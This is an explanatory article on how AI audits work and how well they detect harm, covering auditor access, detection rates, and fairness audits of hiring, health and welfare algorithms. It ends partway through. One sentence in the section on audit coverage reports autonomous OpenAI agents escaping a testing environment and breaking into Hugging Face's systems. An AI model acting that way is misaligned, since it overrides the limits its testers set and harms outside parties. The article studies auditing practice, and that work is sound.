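# Auditing AI systems for harm: fairness, privacy and consent audits, and what they detect

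## What an AI audit is and how to tell whether it works

An AI audit is a systematic check of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, its data or the organisation that operates it against a stated standard, with a reported finding. Auditors examine hiring software, the risk scores that US courts use for defendants, facial recognition, social media feeds and chatbots. Some audits are required by law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists several such laws, including New York City's rule that an independent auditor must test automated hiring tools for bias every year, and the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms. Academics, journalists and campaigners carry out many other audits without a legal mandate.

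People who talk about an AI audit may mean either of two things, because the word "audit" has two histories. In 1844 the British Parliament began to require company directors to give investors audited accounts, and the word later spread to safety checks of workplaces, food and aircraft. Social scientists use it for a field experiment in which two testers who differ in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and the researcher compares how the landlord treats them. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes a 2014 proposal to apply that experiment to algorithms.

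### Standard, evidence, finding, consequence

*Audit*, a glossary page of the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), defines an audit in general as an independent, documented process for obtaining evidence and judging how far something meets the audit criteria. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) adds that the auditor gives the findings to the audited company, the public or another body such as a regulator. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) adds that the purpose is accountability, and counts a check as an audit only if the people doing it are separate from the team that built the system. Together these definitions give an audit four parts: a standard, evidence, a finding and a consequence.

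The standard can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as a numerical threshold, and the choice of standard can determine the audit's result. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a US tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Each claim held under a different fairness standard, so the data alone could not settle the dispute.

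Evidence may be a system's outputs, past decisions, documents, source code or interviews with staff. In the finding, the auditor states how far the evidence meets the standard. The consequence is what somebody then does, such as repairing the system, fining the operator or withdrawing the product, and the auditor usually has no power to impose it. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits in general produce information, which others must understand and use.

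Several related activities share some of these parts. A benchmark test scores models on a fixed set of tasks, mostly before release, so developers can compare them. It doesn't set a standard that a particular system must meet in actual use, and developers can tune a product to the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines in emissions tests. An auditor may still use benchmark scores as evidence.

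An impact assessment is a forecast, usually by the operator, of the harm a system might do and the steps that would reduce it. Canadian federal institutions, for instance, fill in a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation before they put an automated decision system into production. Cen and Alur class some of these assessments as internal audits. Separating the two seems more useful, because an audit records what somebody observed rather than what the operator expects.

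Continuous monitoring follows a system's behaviour after release, often automatically. It is harder to separate from auditing, and Vadlamani and colleagues would like auditing to become a form of monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) strengthens their case by warning that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. It proposes that every finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change.

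### Who audits, and what they can see

What an auditor can learn depends on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual terms for the kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and read the outputs, as any user of a chatbot does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and lets the auditor retrain it to search for dormant abilities. The paper uses "outside-the-box" access to mean access to the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Without this material, even an auditor who has the weights cannot check how the developer collected the data.

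Developers' own teams see the most but rarely publish what they find. One finding that did become public came from Amazon, which abandoned a hiring algorithm in 2018 after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Hired firms see only what their contract allows. The hiring-software company pymetrics let contractors examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data, and published the full results. Critics objected when the company marketed the work as a third-party audit, because it had paid for the study and its employees were among the co-authors. Its competitor HireVue made its auditor's final report available only under a non-disclosure agreement.

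Regulators can often demand documents and logs, and sometimes access to the model itself. Researchers, journalists, civil society groups and the people a system affects mostly work from outside, with black-box access. But users encounter failures in daily life that no tester thought to look for.

The labels for these groups differ between papers, which can confuse readers. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call a firm hired by the audited company a "second-party" auditor, Cen and Alur call it "external", and Birhane and colleagues call it "internal". A third-party audit, in the stricter sense, is done by someone who did not build the system, is not a party to its use, and has no contract with the audited company.

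More independent auditors tend to get less access, so readers learn little from an auditor's name unless they also know what the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to describe this, from lower levels, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company says, to the highest, where the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report experiments showing that more access does not help every audit equally.

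### The harms that audits look for

Each main type of audit is aimed at a different harm and examines different material.

| Harm | Type of audit | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment of a group | Fairness audit | Outcomes of real decisions by group, or matched tests, in which the inputs are identical except for a group marker such as a name |
| Exposure of personal data | Privacy audit | Whether a model or its outputs reveal individual people's records |
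| Mishandling of data | Data governance audit | How an organisation obtained, documented, protected, used and deleted its data |
| Use without permission | Consent audit | Whether people or rights holders agreed to the use of their data, work or likeness |
| Dangerous or deceptive behaviour | Audit of chatbot behaviour | Replies to test prompts and conversations with users |

Human oversight, a person's power to check, change or reject individual outputs, spans the categories in the table. A reviewer can catch an unfair decision or a dangerous reply one case at a time, while an audit usually looks for a pattern over many cases.

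An AI system can fail where its model, the software around it and the people who operate it interact, even if every component passes its own test. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents for audits of these interactions and found 58. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed or conceptualised a method instead of applying an existing one. The paper also cites a count in which 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. Slow effects on society are even harder to detect because they may take years to become visible.

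### What audit tools help with

The most detailed account of the tools auditors use is *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, by Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024). They collected 390 tools, counting software, checklists, frameworks and other resources, and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. They then sorted the tools by the stage of an audit each one serves.

| Stage | Tools |
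|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 184 |
| Analysing performance | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data from outside | 42 |
| Advocacy for change | 13 |
| Access to data and models through the operator | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

(The counts add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage.) The standards category is large, with 184 tools, but 75 are statements of principle, 41 are checklists or similar self-assessments, and only 8% include any code or data. The tools for performance mostly measure accuracy, explain a model's outputs or compute fairness metrics, and just two serve qualitative analysis.

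Auditors have fairly little help in learning which systems exist and whom they hurt, and almost none in getting results to people who could act on them. Practitioners described in interviews another gap that the table does not show. They spent much of their time cleaning and interpreting data, which one government auditor put at 90% of the work, but Ojewale and colleagues found no tool designed for it. Outside auditors also feared retaliation, with some reason. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated. One journalist still preferred to work from outside, saying that people a company invites in see only what it chooses to show them.

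The collection ended in September 2023, so it misses newer tools for testing chatbots, and it leans towards English-language tools from Western organisations. Several practitioners doubted whether popular tools for analysing performance were valid at all, which matters despite these gaps. None of the seven stages is a test of the audit itself.

### Judging an audit as a detector

An audit that either flags or passes a system can be judged like a medical test, by its detection rate and its false alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of harmful systems that the audit flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless systems that it flags.

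Cen and Alur derive these numbers by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. They express the standard as a function *g* of the system *f*, so that the system complies when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. Suppose a rule says that a hiring tool's selection rates for two groups may differ by at most five percentage points. Then *g*(*f*) is the size of the difference minus five points. The auditor starts from a presumption, here that the system complies, and gives it up only if the evidence is strong enough:

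- detection rate = P(flag | *g*(*f*) > 0)
- false alarm rate = P(flag | *g*(*f*) ≤ 0)

If the auditor presumes compliance, a company gains by handing over little data, because weak evidence rarely overturns a presumption. Presuming a violation instead gives the company a reason to supply evidence. In either case, a statistical test can reject the presumption but cannot confirm it. A finding of "no significant bias" therefore doesn't prove that a system is fair, and in a small sample it is a likely result even for a biased system.

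An example shows how much passing an audit lowers the chance that a system is harmful. Suppose 20 of 100 systems are harmful, and an audit flags 60% of the harmful systems and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Before the audit, a system picked at random had a 20% chance of being harmful. After a pass the chance is 8 in 80, or 10%. In general, if *p* is the share of harmful systems, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false alarm rate, then

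P(harmful | pass) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)] = 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10.

So the pass halves the risk but is far from a guarantee. An audit that flagged 10% of harmful and harmless systems alike would be useless, because 18 of the 90 systems it passed would be harmful and the chance of harm would stay at 20%. Flags can also mislead, especially where harm is rare. If only 5 of the 100 systems were harmful, the original audit would flag 3 of them along with 9 or 10 harmless ones, so about three flags in four would be false.

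Many audits produce a score instead of a verdict, for example an estimate of how likely a chatbot's reply is to be a lie. The auditor then picks a cut-off, and a lower one catches more harm but raises more false alarms. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all possible cut-offs in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The pass-or-fail audit in the example has an AUROC of 0.75. However, AUROC averages over cut-offs that no auditor would choose. An auditor who can tolerate very few false alarms needs to know the detection rate at that low false alarm rate, which can be poor even when the AUROC is respectable.

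Both rates also apply only to what the audit examined. Coverage is the share of the relevant systems, behaviours or harms that the audit reached. If an audit reaches half of the harms and detects 60% of those, it finds 30% of the total. Goyal and colleagues describe a recent case of narrow coverage. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

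Calculating a detection rate requires cases where it is already known whether harm is present. Auditors usually lack these in practice, because they seldom hear about the harms they overlook. Researchers therefore build the cases themselves. For their fairness experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models on synthetic data and rewarded or penalised a gap between two groups during training. They knew the true gap in every model and could compare the auditor's estimate with it.

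Running an audit on data with no real problem to find shows how often it raises false alarms. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tests audits that search for types of question on which a language model makes unusually many errors. It shuffles the errors at random, which destroys any real pattern, and counts how often the audit still reports one. On LongBench v2, a benchmark for language models, the audit reported at least one false pattern in 22.6% of shuffles when it used 100 decoys (artificial patterns that calibrate the search) and in 9.8% when it used 1,000. Adding a check on data set aside for that purpose reduced the 9.8% to 3.7%.

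Built cases contain only the harms that a researcher thought of, in forms the researcher could create, so detection rates from them probably overstate how well an audit finds harms that nobody anticipated. They are still much better evidence than an audit's own list of discoveries, which shows that the audit can find something but not how much it missed.

### Finding a harm, acting on it and ending it

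Most people want an audit to report the faults it detects. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a mathematical model of audits of AI agents, separates the chance that an auditor catches a fault from the chance that the auditor reports it. The model assumes a reporting chance of 60%, a figure that was not measured, for internal audits, the least independent kind to which it gives any credit. If such an audit also detected 60% of faults, it would report only 36% of all faults.

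In Kun's account of accountability, somebody with authority must then obtain the information, discuss it with those responsible and be able to impose a sanction. Kun treats the change to the AI system as a separate, final step. Judging an audit therefore requires evidence on three questions: whether the audit finds the harm, whether anyone acts on the finding, and whether the harm then stops. Success on one does not show success on the others, and Birhane and colleagues found that only a subset of audits lead to accountability. If operators acted on the findings for half of the 12 harmful systems flagged in the example, and two-thirds of those repairs worked, the harm would end in 4 of the original 20 systems.

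## Fairness audits of real decisions

An auditor who wants to know whether a system disadvantages a group can start with the decisions it has already made. The records show who applied, what the system decided, and sometimes which group each person belongs to. The auditor counts how often each group got the good outcome and checks whether the gap between groups is bigger than chance would explain. Choosing what to count is harder than the arithmetic, and two competent auditors can reach opposite findings from the same records.

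### From records to a finding

The auditor first chooses which decision to measure. Many AI systems make only part of a decision. A hiring tool, for example, may recommend candidates whom a recruiter then interviews or ignores, so the auditor could count recommendations, interviews or job offers. The apparent size of a disparity also depends on whether the auditor compares pass rates or rejection rates. If a tool passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the pass rates look similar, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

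An auditor also needs to know each person's group, but this information is often missing. Employers may not ask about race, and applicants may decline to answer. The auditor can limit the audit to people who did answer, or guess each person's group from a name or address, which adds errors of its own.

With labels in hand, the auditor computes a selection rate for each group and divides it by the rate of the most selected group. For a group 1 and the most selected group 2:

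- selection rate: *s* = number selected / number of applicants
- impact ratio: *r* = *s*₁ / *s*₂

US regulators treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). This is known as the "four-fifths rule". Adverse impact is the legal term for a selection process that puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

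A low ratio can be an accident. If an employer selects 5 of 10 White applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.6, but two different decisions would have closed the gap. Auditors therefore add a significance test, usually the two-proportion z-test. It compares the gap with the amount of random variation to expect in groups of that size:

- combined selection rate: *p* = (*n*₁*s*₁ + *n*₂*s*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)
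- test statistic: *z* = |*s*₁ − *s*₂| / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups. If the system treated the groups alike, *z* would reach 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so auditors usually take 1.96 as the cut-off. In the example with ten applicants per group, *z* is 0.9. Auditors also need the ratio, because in a very large sample even a trivial gap is statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants in each group, rates of 50% and 49% give a *z* of about 4.5.

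Requiring both conditions reduces false alarms, but it also makes the audit more likely to miss real disparities when samples are small. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 60% for White applicants and 42% for Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. With 30 applicants in each group, an auditor who requires both conditions would flag the tool between a quarter and a third of the time. With 300 in each group, the auditor would flag it about 95% of the time.

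In US law, adverse impact can be enough to open an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may be able to show that the selection method serves a business need and that no less discriminatory method would serve it equally well. The rule's future is uncertain. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) still stood in June 2026, but Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines for review.

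### How pooling hides harm

An employer with several jobs, or a software company with many clients, can put all its decisions into one calculation. That makes the sample bigger, but it can also hide the harm that the auditor is looking for. Suppose an employer fills two jobs:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.75 |
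| Job B | 120 of 400 (30%) | 22 of 100 (22%) | 0.73 |
| Both jobs pooled | 200 of 500 (40%) | 262 of 500 (52.4%) | 1.31 |

Black applicants have lower selection rates than White applicants for both jobs, and both jobs fail the four-fifths rule. Yet the pooled rates favour Black applicants, because most of them applied for job A, which is easier to get, while most White applicants applied for job B. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An auditor who saw only the pooled figures would report adverse impact against White applicants, with an impact ratio of 0.76 and a *z* of 3.9.

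Looking at each job separately avoids this mistake but leaves fewer people in each test. The gap in job A is significant (*z* = 3.7), but the gap in job B is not (*z* = 1.6), so an auditor who requires both conditions would flag job A and pass job B, even though job B's impact ratio is slightly worse.

Running many separate tests also produces more false alarms. If an auditor tests 772 jobs at the 5% level and no job has a real gap, about 39 will still show a statistically significant gap. The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The auditor first computes a p-value for each job, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The auditor then ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and keeps only the *k* smallest as findings. On average,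 no more than about 5% of the findings should then be false.

### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of pooling on real hiring decisions. It uses records from the hiring-software company pymetrics, covering 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto the findings.

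Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as attention to risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those above 0.5, which leaves out 41.8% of applicants on average. Because each position receives about 2,400 applications, the authors assume that recruiters rarely look at applicants who aren't recommended.

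With all the applications pooled, pymetrics passed. The tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The Black rate divided by the White rate is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. Averaging the ratios for individual positions gives a lower figure for Black applicants, 0.84, which also passes.

The results for individual positions were different. Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race, and required both an impact ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap.

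| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received more applications than most, so they affected disproportionately many people. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives 26% of applicants, but that figure is the share of applications.) If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the flagged positions at the same rate as the most selected group,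 about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

The corrected results are the safer estimate of how common the problem is. The uncorrected count may still matter to a regulator, who can investigate one suspicious employer without testing hundreds of others. Even grouping positions by occupation hid the problem everywhere except in architecture and engineering, where the average impact ratios were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

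Gender made little difference by itself, with adverse impact against women at 17 positions and against men at one. But about 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against their group, compared with 35% of those from Black men. An auditor who checked race and gender separately would have missed this difference.

#### What earlier audits of the company missed

Researchers at pymetrics had already published an analysis of selection rates across many groups and found nothing that would prompt legal scrutiny. Their arithmetic seems to have been right, since Bommasani and colleagues got similar results when they pooled the data. But US rules judge adverse impact job by job, and a pooled audit would have flagged none of the 82 positions. Sarah Bana, one of the paper's authors, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that the earlier research also covered far fewer positions,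 some of them overseas. She had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice, and suspects that buyers don't question a vendor's claim that it has audited its product.

The outside audit that pymetrics paid for also missed the problem, but for different reasons. Its researchers inspected seven models, whereas the later study's data involved 555. They found that pymetrics had constrained the seven during training to avoid adverse impact, but a constraint on training data can't guarantee equal treatment of later applicants, who may differ from the people in that data. Checking that a safeguard exists is useful, but auditors also need to measure outcomes when the system is in use.

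The study has no causal evidence to explain the gaps. The models did not use an applicant's race or name as inputs, but Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, one game measures appetite for risk by having people inflate balloons, and someone close to poverty may reasonably play it more cautiously. The employees whose data pymetrics used to train the models may also have been a fairly uniform group.

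#### What the new study could have missed

The study's biggest weakness is that race is missing for about 60% of applicants. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, and applicants decided whether to answer. More than half of the 1,746 positions had too few answers to test for adverse impact against Black applicants. According to the paper, its results probably underestimate the total harm, because they leave out affected people who didn't answer and positions that couldn't be tested. That is probably right for the number of people, but less certain for the share of positions, because employers who let pymetrics collect race data may differ from those who refused. The 10.6% is best read as a result for the positions tested, not an estimate for all 1,746.

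The study also applies a US standard to applicants worldwide, many of whom live in countries where other racial categories would make more sense. It covers only recommendations, so it doesn't show how many of the people pymetrics turned down would otherwise have got the job, or how well they would have done it.

Bommasani and colleagues also checked whether the same people were rejected for every position they applied for, a harm that comparing groups can't reveal. Pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer, so one person's applications to different employers may not be independent. Among people who applied for four positions, the tool rejected 10% for all four. If the decisions had been independent and each model had rejected the average 41.8%, about 3% (0.418⁴) would have been rejected for all four. As a check, they examined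 an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every company was close to what independent decisions would produce.

The researchers also had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But applicants would have had to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. An employer could pass a fairness audit for every group and still be part of this pattern of correlated rejections.

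### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates don't account for who should have been selected. If a larger share of one group has the qualification or problem that a system looks for, different rates may be justified, and equal rates may mean the system makes more mistakes about one group. When auditors know how cases turned out, they can compare the system's mistakes across groups.

Take a system that flags people for investigation. It can flag someone with a real problem (a true positive, TP) or someone without one (a false positive, FP). It can also leave alone someone without a problem (a true negative, TN) or someone with one (a false negative, FN). From these four counts, the auditor computes for each group:

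- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of people without a problem whom the system flags
- false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of people with a problem whom it misses
- error-rate gap = one group's error rate minus the other's

These are error rates of the system, not of the audit.

As a formula, calibration means that the same score *R* carries the same chance of the outcome *Y* in both groups:

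P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, group 1) = P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, group 2), for every score *r*

For a system that either flags a person or does not, this requires, among other things, that flags are correct equally often in both groups.

It seems reasonable to demand equal error rates and calibration together. In general, that is impossible when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who really have the problem. Suppose a system examines 100 people from each of two groups:

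| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a real problem | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of real problems found | 60% | 60% |
| Share of flags that are right | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 10 / 50 = 20% | 4 / 80 = 5% |

The system finds the same share of real problems in both groups and its flags are equally reliable. Yet an innocent person in group 1 is four times as likely to face an investigation. The cause is in the arithmetic. Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the share of real problems that the system finds and *v* the share of its flags that are right. Out of *N* people, it correctly flags *Nbt*. Since these make up a share *v* of all flags, there are *Nbt*(1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Dividing by the *N*(1 − *b*) people without a problem gives

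false positive rate = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *t*

Suppose a system finds the same share of true cases in two groups, and the same share of its flags are correct in each. If the groups have different base rates, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the flags are always correct or the system finds no true cases. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, involved this conflict between measures, with ProPublica relying on false positive rates and the developer on calibration.

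The auditor therefore has to decide which kind of error matters most. No formula settles this, and the auditor should ideally decide before seeing the results. A false positive in a fraud check wastes an innocent person's time and worries them, while a false negative in cancer screening may lead to a death.

Outcome data are also hard to get. An employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so Bommasani and colleagues could compute selection rates for pymetrics but not error rates. Even when outcome data exist, they may measure the wrong thing.

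### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and the hospital automatically put forward patients whose risk scores were above the 97th percentile for its programme.

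The algorithm did well on calibration for cost, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score cost roughly the same in the following year. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia than White patients with the same score.

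The developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much a patient would cost, and the hospital used that prediction to measure how sick the patient was. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because poverty and distrust keep people from getting care. A model that predicted costs perfectly would therefore still have underestimated how sick Black patients were.

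To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The proportion of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that ranked patients by the illnesses they turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance. It is easy to mistake for the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, which is how *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes it. The researchers who ran the simulation also trained new models. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted costs and 26.7% Black when it predicted chronic conditions. Changing the target nearly doubled the share but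 left it well below 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu are right that an auditor who accepts the operator's target can certify an unfair system as fair, because every later calculation compares the system with that target. They propose that auditors ask who chose the target, which alternatives they considered and why the proxy represents the real goal. Obermeyer and colleagues could also test the target, because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective as well as separate medical records. An auditor with only the scores and costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

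### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2019, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model intended to fairly identify welfare applications that deserved investigation. An investigation can include a demand for bank statements or a home visit. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city consulted experts and repeatedly tested for bias, but that its advisory council of welfare recipients and advocates still opposed the project.

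Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by an investigative newsroom, gives four fairness measures for the original model:

| Measure | Formula | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
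| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By three of these measures, the model produced worse results for non-Dutch applicants, but its flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants. The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, and a difference in base rates is mathematically expected to produce this conflict. Those base rates are doubtful because they depend on investigators' judgement, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

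The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is practical because an auditor only has to follow up the people the model flagged. It also makes the gap between groups look smaller. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, compared with 70% when counting only applicants who had done nothing wrong.

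Before deploying the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Wrongful flags were nearly twice as common for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which is rare. They had the opposite bias, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

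The data scientists then tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and they did the reverse among cases that had not deserved it. This weakened the link the model had learned between nationality and suspicion, and the two groups' false positive shares became almost equal. The City of Amsterdam wrote in its public description of the pilot that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

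In the summer of 2023, the city used the model to screen nearly 1,600 live applications. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than the city had planned and was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look. The city ended the pilot in November 2023.

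Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports points out that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. That would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why it flagged the wrong groups. With 1,600 applications, some of the change could also be chance. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, fairness researcher Hilde Weerts says that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred". That seems a little too strong, because Amsterdam's test before launch found a real bias in the first model while nobody was at risk. But the corrected model's test result was reassuring and did not hold for the next set of applicants.

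The correction also worsened a bias that the city had not checked for. Parents who cared for children full time were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting by nationality widened the gap. Lighthouse Reports discovered this by checking for bias by parenthood. No model can achieve equality on every measure at once, but one that makes better predictions for the worse-off group can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off when it compares fairness corrections to a game of whack-a-mole, in which less bias by one measure always means more by another.

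Outsiders could check all this only because the city cooperated. Data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. Still, the main findings agreed with the city's internal reports, which were not favorable to the model.

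After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

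## Fairness audits with matched test cases

An outsider without access to past decisions can still audit a system by making up cases. The auditor writes an input, copies it, changes only a marker of group membership, such as a name or a dialect, and sends both versions to the system. One pair of answers proves little, because many systems are sensitive to trivial changes or vary their answers at random. The auditor therefore repeats the test over many pairs and estimates the average difference.

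The method comes from hiring experiments with fictitious applicants. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Patrick Kline and colleagues later ran the 83,000-application experiment that Bommasani and colleagues used to check their pymetrics results. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) puts the racial gap in that experiment at 2.1 points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives 1.6 points when comparing applications within the same employers and occupations.

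Gao and colleagues then applied the same design to 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real job postings and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model played a hiring manager who saw one candidate at a time and decided whether to offer a phone interview. That gave 24,024 pairs per model.

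### How many queries an audit needs

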